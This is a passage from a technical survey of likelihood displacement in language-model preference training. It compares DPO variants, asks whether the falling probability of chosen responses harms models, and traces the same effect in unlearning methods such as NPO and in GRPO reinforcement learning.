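| No filtering of very easy rejected responses | 137.4 | 73.4 | 87.4 |

According to the abstract, the cooling weight is the main source of the gains, but replacing it with a constant lowered CIDEr by only 1.1 points. Leaving the easiest rejected responses in the data lowered it by 5.2 points, and skipping the modified SFT stage lowered it by 5.0. These results support avoiding easy rejected responses, but removing them seems to matter more than scaling their weight.

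### SquaredPO

SquaredPO comes from replacing the KL divergence in the RLHF problem with a penalty that is lowest at the reference probability. Pipano and colleagues write its loss as DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response:

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{x_1}\ln x_1 - \frac{\beta}{x_2}\ln x_2\right).$$

If a response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its $\beta$ becomes ten times as large. Pipano and colleagues expect this to counteract a fall in the chosen response's probability. However, the rejected response's $\beta$ grows in the same way, and grows more if that response's probability falls further. At $\beta = 0.1$, policy A from the three-response example has a SquaredPO loss of 0.572, while policy B's is almost zero. The loss by itself therefore does not favour the policy that keeps the chosen response likely.

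A more likely reason for the smaller decline is that SquaredPO stops training on a pair much sooner. Suppose the chosen response stays at its reference probability and $\beta$ is 0.01, as in Pipano's experiments. Once the rejected response's log-ratio reaches −6, the expression inside the sigmoid is $0.01 \times 6 \times e^6 \approx 24$, and the pair has almost no further effect on training. DPO would need a margin of about 2,400 to reach the same value.

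When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO removed the steepest falls in the chosen responses' probability. Of the chosen responses that had become less likely after one epoch, 4.2% kept falling through the next three. For Qwen2 0.5B on UltraFeedback, 1.6% did. Both percentages are far lower than with DPO.

They also had GPT-4 compare the Llama models' summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the model before preference training. The table gives the trained models' win rates.

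| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that longer DPO training caused, but its win rate never rose much above 50%, so by this measure the model's summaries were about as good as before preference training. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% and 29.6%, adjusted for length) and MT-Bench (7.924 and 7.925). Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, which may have hurt its results. All output tests used one model, one preference dataset, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

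### Updates from selected tokens or pairs

The methods so far treat each response as a unit. Yuan and colleagues also suggested a sparse variant, in which the model learns a mask that limits the loss to a few important tokens, to keep words shared by both responses from lowering the chosen response's probability. If the mask keeps only "positive" and "negative" in the sentiment example, the loss no longer pushes directly on the shared words, though their probabilities can still change through shared parameters. The approach is harder to apply when the two responses are worded differently throughout, because there may be no small set of tokens that captures why one is better.

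ComPO, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, instead treats some pairs differently. It first runs DPO on pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by more than 3. It then uses the remaining pairs without computing a gradient of any preference loss:

1. Make 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer, each starting from the current parameters.
2. For each change, check whether the chosen responses in a batch become more likely on average and the rejected ones less likely.
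3. Combine the changes into one direction, counting those that pass the check positively and the rest negatively, and drop its smallest entries.
4. Take a step in this direction if more than 20% of the changes passed, with a larger step the more of them did.

The check rules out changes that lower the probability of both responses, even if they widen the margin. The combined step doesn't have to pass the check, so the method makes displacement less likely but can't prevent it entirely.

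The next table compares ordinary DPO on all UltraFeedback pairs with DPO followed by ComPO. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates, and Arena-Hard figures are plain win rates on difficult prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 9.7 → 11.7 | 2.9 → 3.2 | 5.79 → 5.77 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.1 → 26.2 | 14.4 → 10.5 | 5.86 → 7.69 |
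| Llama 3 8B Base | 4.1 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 12.1 | 6.23 → 6.44 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32.6 → 35.8 | 22.9 → 23.1 | 7.93 → 8.05 |

AlpacaEval scores rose for all four models, but results on the other tests were mixed. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the MT-Bench score rose by 1.8 points while the Arena-Hard win rate fell by more than a quarter.

These gains also seem unlikely to come from preventing displacement. In repeated trials on one preference pair with Llama 3 8B Instruct, ComPO raised the log-probability of the chosen response by at most 0.03 and lowered that of the rejected response by at most 0.12. Both changes are in the intended direction, but they are hundreds of times smaller than the declines other groups measured under DPO.

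## Whether the decline harms the trained model

Many models improve under DPO while their chosen responses lose probability, so the decline can't always be harmful. In other cases the model's behaviour also gets clearly worse, as in Razin and colleagues' safety experiments, where models became less likely to refuse. The outcome seems to depend on how many answers to a prompt are acceptable, how good the chosen response is compared with what the model would write anyway, which responses gain the lost probability, and how long training lasts.

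### Why a decline can be harmless

Let $G$ be the set of all acceptable responses to a prompt $x$. The share of acceptable answers that users get is the sum

$$\pi_\theta(G\mid x) = \sum_{y\in G}\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

For an essay or a summary, the chosen response contributes a tiny fraction of the total probability of acceptable responses, so that total can rise even if the chosen response's probability falls from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-46}$. If the only acceptable response is a single token, the chosen response accounts for the whole total, and any decline in its probability makes the model worse.

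Mathematics lies between these extremes, because a problem has one correct answer but many correct solutions. A decline in the chosen response's probability does not necessarily lower accuracy there. Plain DPO improved Pang and colleagues' model on GSM8K, and Yan and colleagues' models scored best in the only setting where the chosen response lost probability.

A decline is even desirable if the chosen response is worse than the model's own answers, the case for which APO-down is meant.

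### The chosen response's probability and answer quality

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two of Cohere's instruction-tuned models, Command R 7B and 35B, for up to one epoch on either UltraFeedback or a private set of more than 100,000 pairs covering conversation, code, safety and tool use. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings of each. The hinge loss stops widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses once it is large enough.

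During training, the researchers measured the average log-probability per token of the chosen responses in held-out pairs. They also had the models answer 433 other prompts. A reward model scored both these answers and those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models, and the researchers used the difference in scores to calculate a win probability.

A higher chosen log-probability did not reliably accompany a higher win probability. A quadratic curve fitted the relationship better than a straight line, with a typical error about 24% smaller for the 7B model and 26% smaller for the 35B model. The best checkpoints often had mid-range chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Very large gaps between the two tended to accompany lower win probabilities, especially with DPO and IPO after about 1,000 steps. Answer length doesn't explain the pattern, since it did not correlate significantly with the chosen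 log-probability.

However, models with a higher chosen log-probability gave more accurate answers on two sets of trivia-style questions, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, which test factual recall. Unlike many of the 433 prompts, these questions usually have only one correct answer.

Shi and colleagues attribute the middle optimum to variety in the models' outputs. Models with a lower chosen log-probability used a wider range of word sequences across prompts. This variety may help them with unfamiliar requests until it becomes excessive. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is again correlational.

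They also added an SFT term to DPO, with four weights at each of three values of $\beta$. The term had little effect on the win probability when it barely changed the chosen log-probability, and raising the chosen log-probability did not always improve it. Keeping the chosen response as likely as possible therefore seems to be the wrong target for general chat. This conclusion rests on the scores of one private reward model, which may be biased toward certain styles.

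### Two warning signs

Shi and colleagues propose two measurements that could show when the decline has gone too far. Both use the model's ten most likely tokens at each position.

The first warning sign is falling entropy among these tokens. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, and is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible at some position, the next token of the chosen response and one alternative:

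| Chosen response's token | Alternative | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

As the chosen response's token becomes less likely, entropy rises until the alternative is equally likely, then falls as the alternative becomes more likely still. Entropy rose and then fell in this way during DPO and IPO training, and the win probability often peaked at about the same time as entropy. After that, variety across prompts kept increasing, but according to Shi and colleagues, the outputs also included more irrelevant or nonsensical tokens.

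The second sign is a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens. It appeared with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising. As the distribution flattens, the model more often samples tokens from outside the top ten and may, for example, switch languages mid-answer.

Falling entropy is ambiguous by itself. Entropy would also drop to 0.29 if the probability of the chosen response's token rose from 0.80 to 0.95, which is what happens in successful SFT. Falling entropy therefore indicates trouble only if the chosen log-probability is falling too. Even then, the alternative that becomes most likely may be just as good as the token it replaces.

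### Why correlations across runs cannot isolate the effect

The pattern that Shi and colleagues found could appear even if the chosen response's probability had no effect on quality. Suppose that when training moves a model a distance $d$ from its starting point, the win rate changes by $4d - d^2$ percentage points and the chosen response's log-probability per token falls by $0.1d$. The win rate rises and then falls because the model first learns the preferences and then overfits.

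| Distance $d$ | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | +3 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +4 |
| 3 | −0.3 | +3 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The best model has an intermediate decline in the chosen response's probability, but only because the decline and the win rate both depend on $d$. Preventing the decline would not improve any of these models.

In real experiments, changing $\beta$, the loss or the number of training steps also changes the rejected response's probability, the variety of the output and the distance from the reference model. Any of these could affect quality. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so a plot with many points may contain much less independent evidence than it seems to.

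In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Llama 2 7B with 13 values of $\beta$ and tested whether each model assigned higher probability to right answers than to wrong ones on three small logic problems. Models with a larger DPO margin did worse, with a correlation of −0.91. For Mistral 7B, the correlation was +0.27. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee ability, but every model in the comparison had a different $\beta$, which could have affected both the margin and the logic scores. The study did not track the chosen response's probability separately from the margin.

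A better test would change the chosen response's probability and as little else as possible. Adding an SFT term comes close, but it also gives the model extra training on good answers. A useful control would apply the same term to other, equally good answers to the same prompts. If the chosen response's decline were the problem, applying the term to that response should help more than applying it to the others. None of the studies described here includes this control.

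### Results on mathematics

The argument for harm is strongest where few answers are correct. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that the gradients of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped much more on MATH than the gradients of paired responses did on Anthropic's chat data or on film reviews. The incorrect solutions also had larger gradients. Under gradient entanglement, a chosen response loses probability in these conditions.

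They then trained three models on the models' own solutions, eight per problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven maths benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| DPO with SFT term | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |

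The last two methods both exist to prevent the decline, but neither consistently beats plain DPO, which suggests that the decline isn't the main obstacle. DPO-Positive did better than DPO on one model and worse on two, and the SFT term made hardly any difference except on Qwen3, where it lowered accuracy. By contrast, Pang and colleagues got an 11-point gain from an SFT term on GSM8K. However, Oh and colleagues don't report log-probabilities for these runs, so the chosen solutions may have lost little probability under DPO in the first place.

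Their own method did best on all three models, with average accuracies of 51.8%, 49.4% and 30.9%. It is a form of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of solutions. It extrapolates from the training so far to estimate how unlikely an incorrect solution will become, and reduces in advance how strongly training lowers that solution's probability. Without this step, correct solutions lost probability along with incorrect ones instead of largely keeping it, and average accuracy was 1.2 to 5.5 points lower, depending on the model. This is some evidence that the decline harms accuracy in mathematics, although the method also changes how strongly the model learns from every other solution.

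#### A comparison of 20 losses

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives under identical conditions. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct on its own solutions to GSM8K problems, five times with each loss. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. One alternative, SimPO, which has no reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length, was significantly worse.

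The table shows DPO and the losses that came out ahead of it by more than 1.5 points.

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4% | +1.7 | 0.219 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |

The correction required a $p$-value below 0.0026. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so with five runs per loss, an alternative would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to meet that threshold. Li's estimate that the experiment could detect differences of 1 point is therefore far too optimistic. The experiment rules out very large gains, but it could have missed smaller ones that a developer would still care about.

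Li concludes that no family of losses stands out. However, all the losses in the table that beat DPO, except IPO, have something in their usual forms that directly supports the chosen response's probability: an SFT loss, a penalty for falling below the reference, or a positive target. This pattern would be expected if the decline did moderate harm on GSM8K. But the losses were grouped this way after the results were known, and Li didn't measure log-probabilities.

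The training code also shuffled the data incorrectly. Twelve of the 20 loss functions had exactly the same final loss in all five runs, but their accuracies differed between runs, so it is unclear what that variation represents. Li fixed the fault and repeated the runs for five methods, including DPO and SimPO, whose ranking did not change.

The results may not carry over to other tasks or model sizes either. On MATH, the five methods Li tested with the small model scored within 0.54 points of each other. On GSM8K, SimPO ranked last with the small model but first with the 7-billion-parameter model.

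### How good the chosen response is

A drop in the chosen response's probability matters more if the model can't write anything as good. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* tests a setting like this, training models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on chosen programs written by human programmers or by models with 32 to 34 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of 500 programming problems solved in at least one of five attempts.

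| Model | Before | DPO | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4 | 11.0 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8 | 25.4 | 27.0 | 25.8 |

DPO alone helped five of the six models, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen programs helped all six more. Running DPO after SFT reduced the number of solved problems for five models, by 1 to 12, and left the sixth unchanged. In separate runs on smaller coding models, the chosen programs lost probability during DPO even when SFT came first. The small losses in accuracy are consistent with DPO undoing some of what the models learned from better programs.

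The researchers expected DPO to be more useful when the goal is efficient code, because a program faster than the chosen one may exist. In five of six models, DPO after SFT raised the share of working programs that ran efficiently. But the share of problems for which a model produced a correct and efficient program rose by at most 0.4 points, and fell by 2.6 points for Magicoder. The researchers suggest that DPO moves probability towards better programs than the chosen one, but their measurements don't support this, because the more efficient programs they tracked also lost probability.

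In Li's GSM8K results, SFT worked better for the weaker model and DPO for the stronger one. The 1.5B model scored 54.4% after SFT on the dataset's reference solutions and 49.1% after DPO. The 7B model scored 75.8% before this training, 76.4% after SFT and 83.9% after DPO. A strong model has less to gain from imitating the reference solutions. Part of the 7B model's gap between SFT and DPO comes from formatting, because the scoring missed some of its correct answers after SFT.

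Training can also harm the model when the rejected response contains correct reasoning. *ChainPrune* (2026) describes a decline in reasoning performance when DPO or SimPO trains a model to prefer shorter solutions, and attributes it to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions moving together. In one of its example pairs, both solutions to an equation use the same mathematical steps. Lowering the probability of the longer, rejected solution therefore lowers the probability of correct reasoning, which could harm the model even if the chosen solution were unaffected.

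### Abilities lost while the chosen response holds steady

A model can lose other abilities even when training keeps the chosen response likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) (not the Yuan who led the work on gradient entanglement) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings. The loss combined DPO, using log-probabilities averaged over each response's tokens, with an SFT term weighted at 0.5. In 378 pairs, the chosen response was a detailed analysis and the rejected one was a shorter version without figures or dates. In the rest, the chosen response called the right software tool and the rejected one the wrong tool.

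Over eight runs, the chosen responses ended with an average log-ratio of +0.05 per token, so they were about as likely as before. The rejected responses ended at −14.2 per token, which makes a typical token more than a million times less likely. Yuan tested the models on three other sets of 160 prompts:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct answer's log-probability per token |
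|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a company's ticker, a section and a date | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The average likelihood of the chosen responses did not fall, so there was no displacement under the formal definition. But correct answers to other prompts lost probability, and accuracy fell most on the task where those answers lost the most.

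The harm to the model's output is far from proportional to the decline in probability. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a correct answer could lose a lot of probability without changing the output, as long as each of its tokens remained the most likely. This may be why the decline did fairly little harm to tool calls.

In the sorting task, the models sometimes invented categories such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These invalid labels peaked at about 20% of answers partway through training and fell to 11% by the end, while valid but wrong labels rose to 26%. Monitoring the chosen reward alone would not have revealed these errors.

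Yuan had no comparison run without the SFT term, so could not tell whether the damage came from pushing down the rejected responses or from training on the chosen ones. The SFT term may have caused the damage, since most of the chosen responses were around 200 words long and the sorting task requires only a label. It may equally have prevented worse damage.

### How long training runs

A small decline early in training may be harmless, but a decline that continues for several epochs more often comes with worse output. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* reports four-epoch training runs on Reddit summaries. Under DPO, the chosen summaries kept losing probability while the model's win rate fell. SquaredPO largely avoided both declines.

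But longer training causes other problems, such as overfitting, which SquaredPO may also limit. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the damage came from the decline in the chosen summaries' probability.

Oh and colleagues saw a more sudden collapse on mathematics. They continued their reinforcement learning runs without the extrapolation step, and the correct solutions kept losing probability. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems dropped clearly at around 14,000 training steps, but stayed fairly stable with the extrapolation step. The correct solutions had been losing probability long before accuracy dropped, so falling log-probability alone would have been a poor signal for when to stop training.

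## The same effect in unlearning and reinforcement learning

Training without DPO's preference pairs can cause a similar effect. Unlearning methods lower the probability of text that a model should forget, and some of that probability goes to rephrasings of the same text. In reinforcement learning, lowering the probability of wrong answers can make correct ones gain less probability or even lose it. Explanations based on shared parameters and similar representations apply to both settings, but those based on the form of the DPO loss mostly don't.

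### Gradient ascent on text to be forgotten

Developers sometimes need to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a trained model. Ideally they would retrain the model without that material (the forget set), but this usually costs too much. In unlearning, they instead train the existing model a little further to try to match the retrained one closely.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses SFT. It minimises the average log-probability of the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$:

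$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The DPO loss can't fall below zero, but this loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Every text also keeps a weight of 1, and the gradients of rare tokens stay large, so training keeps pushing down the probability of text that the model has already stopped producing.

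In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use the term "catastrophic collapse" for the damage gradient ascent does to a model. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on TOFU, a benchmark with profiles of 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each, and then tried to make it forget some of the profiles. When 1% of the authors were to be forgotten, gradient ascent brought the model closest to one retrained without them at the sixth step, and then the results got drastically worse. Gradient ascent also quickly destroyed the model's general abilities and left it writing gibberish.

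*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) reports the same collapse in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model still gave about 87% of the planted test answers after 100 steps of gradient ascent, but after 400 steps it scored zero on all 360 test questions. A model that can no longer answer anything would also score zero, so the score alone does not show that the model forgot only the planted answers.

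### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, treats the forgotten text as a rejected response without a chosen one. If $a$ is the text's log-ratio, dropping the chosen response from the DPO loss and rescaling gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma(-\beta a)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1+e^{\beta a}\right)\right].$$

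This loss is never negative. Its slope in $a$, which is the weight on the text's gradient, is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta e^{\beta a}}{1+e^{\beta a}} = 2\sigma(\beta a).$$

NPO's weight starts at 1, as in gradient ascent, and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes less likely. It equals $2/\beta$ times DPO's weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ for a pair whose chosen response stays at its reference probability. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

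The difference in speed is large. Suppose that the text's gradient keeps the same length and that gradient ascent lowers its log-probability by 1 per unit of training time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the times needed are:

| Fall in log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 | 50 | 762 |
| 100 | 100 | about 110,000 |

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression. The distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Because the weight never reaches zero, NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

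Combining NPO with an SFT loss on data the model should keep was the only method that made the model forget 10% of the authors, by a statistical comparison with the retrained model, while largely preserving its other abilities. With more weight on the SFT loss, it also worked for 90%. A moderate weight on this loss improved forgetting, perhaps because it preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts. The SFT loss resembles the SFT term added to DPO, but it applies to other prompts, so it doesn't specify how the model should answer the forgotten questions.

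### Where the probability goes after unlearning

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU. Llama 3.2 1B had learned that an invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO cut the probability score of this answer from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap between the model's answer and the original fell from 1.00 to 0.20. When asked again, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English."

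To see whether this was typical, they generated many answers with the original model and sorted them by probability. The most likely fifth were closest in meaning to the forgotten answers. Both gradient ascent and NPO raised the probability of this group at first. Gradient ascent later lowered it as the model broke down, but under NPO the increase lasted. A language model judge also rated the NPO model's answers as much closer to the forgotten ones than the retrained model's answers were.

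Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect, but the text to be forgotten starts out very likely, unlike in the case Ren and Sutherland describe. In the earlier four-token example, five steps that push down the first token change the probabilities from 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 to 0.12, 0.81, 0.06 and 0.01, so the second token gains almost all the probability that the first loses. If the second token begins a rephrasing of the same fact, the model has forgotten very little.

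*ReLearn* (2025) shows such a swap in Llama 2, where NPO made the second most likely token the most likely. Gradient ascent also suppressed the other likely tokens, which left the probability spread over random ones.

Greedy decoding, where the model always picks the likeliest token, can also hide what remains. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled 200 answers to each TOFU question from versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They estimated how often at least one answer in a set would reveal the forgotten fact:

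| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model had never seen these facts, so its 62.2% presumably reflects lucky guesses and scoring errors. Against that baseline, NPO removed about 69% of the excess leakage for one answer and 53% for 128. The figures don't show whether the leaks came from rephrasings or from probability left on the original wording.

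RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples answers and expands the forget set with those that leak. It leaks far less than a model retrained without the forget data, so it goes beyond imitating that model and also suppresses correct guesses.

Li and colleagues' BS-S method also lowers the probability of the model's own likely answers, by sampling them and adding them to the forget set. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to forget 5% of the authors in the dataset, BS-S had a combined score for forgetting and retained ability of 0.60, against 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for the retrained model. At 10%, BS-S scored only 0.01 higher than NPO. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the two methods were about equally good at forgetting, but BS-S kept more general knowledge. The model's MMLU score fell from 58% to 54% with BS-S and to 44% with NPO.

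BS-T, a version that needs less computation, applies part of the push to the likely alternatives to each token. If these alternatives have a total probability $Z$ and get a share $\lambda$ of the push, the direct rise in each one's logit is multiplied by $1-\lambda/Z$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $Z$ near 1, the logits still rise, but about half as fast. In the experiments, the likely answers lost probability anyway, possibly because pushes at other positions affected them through shared parameters. One variant of *SHRED* (2026) also demotes likely alternatives along with the memorised token.

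### GRPO and lazy likelihood displacement

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that developers often use to train models to reason. The model samples several answers to a question, and a checker usually gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a share $q$ of the answers is correct, the advantages are

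$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training pushes up the log-probability of every token in a correct answer and pushes down that of every token in a wrong one, in proportion to these weights. The weights sum to zero over the group, and a group that is all correct or all wrong has no effect.

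In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what this does to correct answers. For each maths question, they sampled eight answers from a small model, made one GRPO update, measured the change in the correct answers' log-probability and reset the model. Some correct answers barely gained probability, and others lost it, most noticeably in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement, a broader term than likelihood displacement, which requires a fall in probability.

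When training ignored the wrong answers, the correct ones usually gained much more probability, several times as much on many questions. But the wrong answers were still useful, because ignoring them over a full training run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lowered average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%.

Gains were smallest where the wrong answers were almost right, or right but in the wrong format. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. It defined the sets properly but left out 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct steps in such an answer as much as the mistake.

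Deng and colleagues took Razin's theorem for longer responses and extended it to groups of answers. In a set of 57 competition problems, a score based on the extended theorem identified 50% of the ten worst-affected problems, compared with 17.5% for a random ranking.

Their remedy, NTHR, calculates each wrong-answer token's influence on the correct answers and reduces the penalty on tokens above a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the correct answers support one another. In the single-update test, this raised the correct answers' gains on every question, and by more than sparing the same number of random tokens did. The table shows average accuracy in percent after full training:

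| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The averages always improve, but they weight small and large tests equally. The 3B model's entire gain comes from the AMC test, where its score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, or five more correct answers out of 40. Its scores on the much larger MATH500 and Olympiad tests fell. There is therefore stronger evidence that NTHR helps correct answers gain probability than that it makes models better at mathematics.

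Correct answers can also lose probability to each other. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) ran GRPO on a toy problem with three correct tokens. The most likely one was sampled most often, so training raised its probability the most. The other two became less likely, while the total probability of a correct answer stayed high. In Razin's terms, this displacement is benign, although it reduces the variety of solutions.

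### Collapse in search agents

GRPO training often breaks down when the model learns to use a search engine over several turns. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to lazy likelihood displacement. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of the correct answers first stagnated, then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while rewards still rose. It then dropped sharply, gradients exploded and training collapsed. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of the correct answers on more than half of the sampled questions.

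By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search. Search results also contain text that the model didn't write, and the model assigns lower probabilities to what it writes after reading them. Less likely answers tend to have larger gradients, so each drop in probability makes the next one steeper.

However, a search shared by correct and wrong answers can't produce a fall by itself. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and both begin with the same search, as do three of the six wrong ones. The pushes on that search add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73, half of what they would be if no wrong answer shared it. Even if all six wrong answers began this way, the sum would be zero. A fall requires interference from different text, such as similar searches in other words or later text in the wrong answers.

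Deng and colleagues added a penalty, LLDS, that applies when a search or other action in a correct answer becomes less likely than before the latest update. It acts only on the tokens that lost probability. DPO-Positive is similar but compares the response with a fixed reference model. GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four models they tried, and LLDS prevented this each time. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 33.6% to 44.1% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 35.0% to 48.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

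The GRPO scores come from an earlier paper's best checkpoints before collapse, so part of the improvement may come from longer training. LLDS also limits changes to the model more generally, so it could stabilise training even if displacement didn't originally cause the instability. Still, the decline began well before the gradients exploded, as one would expect if it contributed to the collapse.

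The weight on wrong answers matters too. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) repeated a GRPO run in which wrong answers dominated the updates. With identical settings, one run stayed fairly stable and another collapsed after about 78 steps.

### Which explanations carry over

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* analyses SFT, DPO and GRPO with the same decomposition. The table compares the features that matter most for displacement:

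| | DPO | Gradient ascent | NPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text pushed down | Fixed responses, often off-policy | Memorised text, likely at first | Memorised text, likely at first | Fresh samples from the model |
| Positive example for the same prompt | Always | None | None | Whenever a wrong answer is pushed down |
| Limit on the push | Weight shrinks as the margin grows | None | Weight shrinks as the text becomes unlikely | Clipping, which limits changes per batch |
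| Shared tokens | Pushes cancel until the responses diverge | No cancellation | No cancellation | Pushes cancel fully or partly in identical contexts |

Gradient entanglement applies most directly to unlearning and reinforcement learning, since it requires only that two outputs depend on the same parameters. Similarity between hidden embeddings predicts which correct answers are harmed under GRPO, as it does for chosen responses under DPO. In unlearning, the same entanglement can damage knowledge that the model should keep.

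The squeezing effect applies less clearly to unlearning. Unlearning has no positive example to counteract squeezing, and likely rephrasings gained probability, which fits the theory. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, rewordings of the rejected response lost probability instead. But ChatGPT wrote those rewordings, whereas Li and colleagues tracked the answers that were most likely under their own model.

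Squeezing should be weak in GRPO because the model samples the wrong answers itself, so training pushes an answer down less often as it becomes rarer. If a text becomes a million times less likely, gradient ascent still pushes it down at full strength and NPO at 40% of full strength with $\beta = 0.1$, while GRPO would sample it only a millionth as often. The search agents' predictions also became more spread out before the collapse, whereas squeezing would concentrate them.

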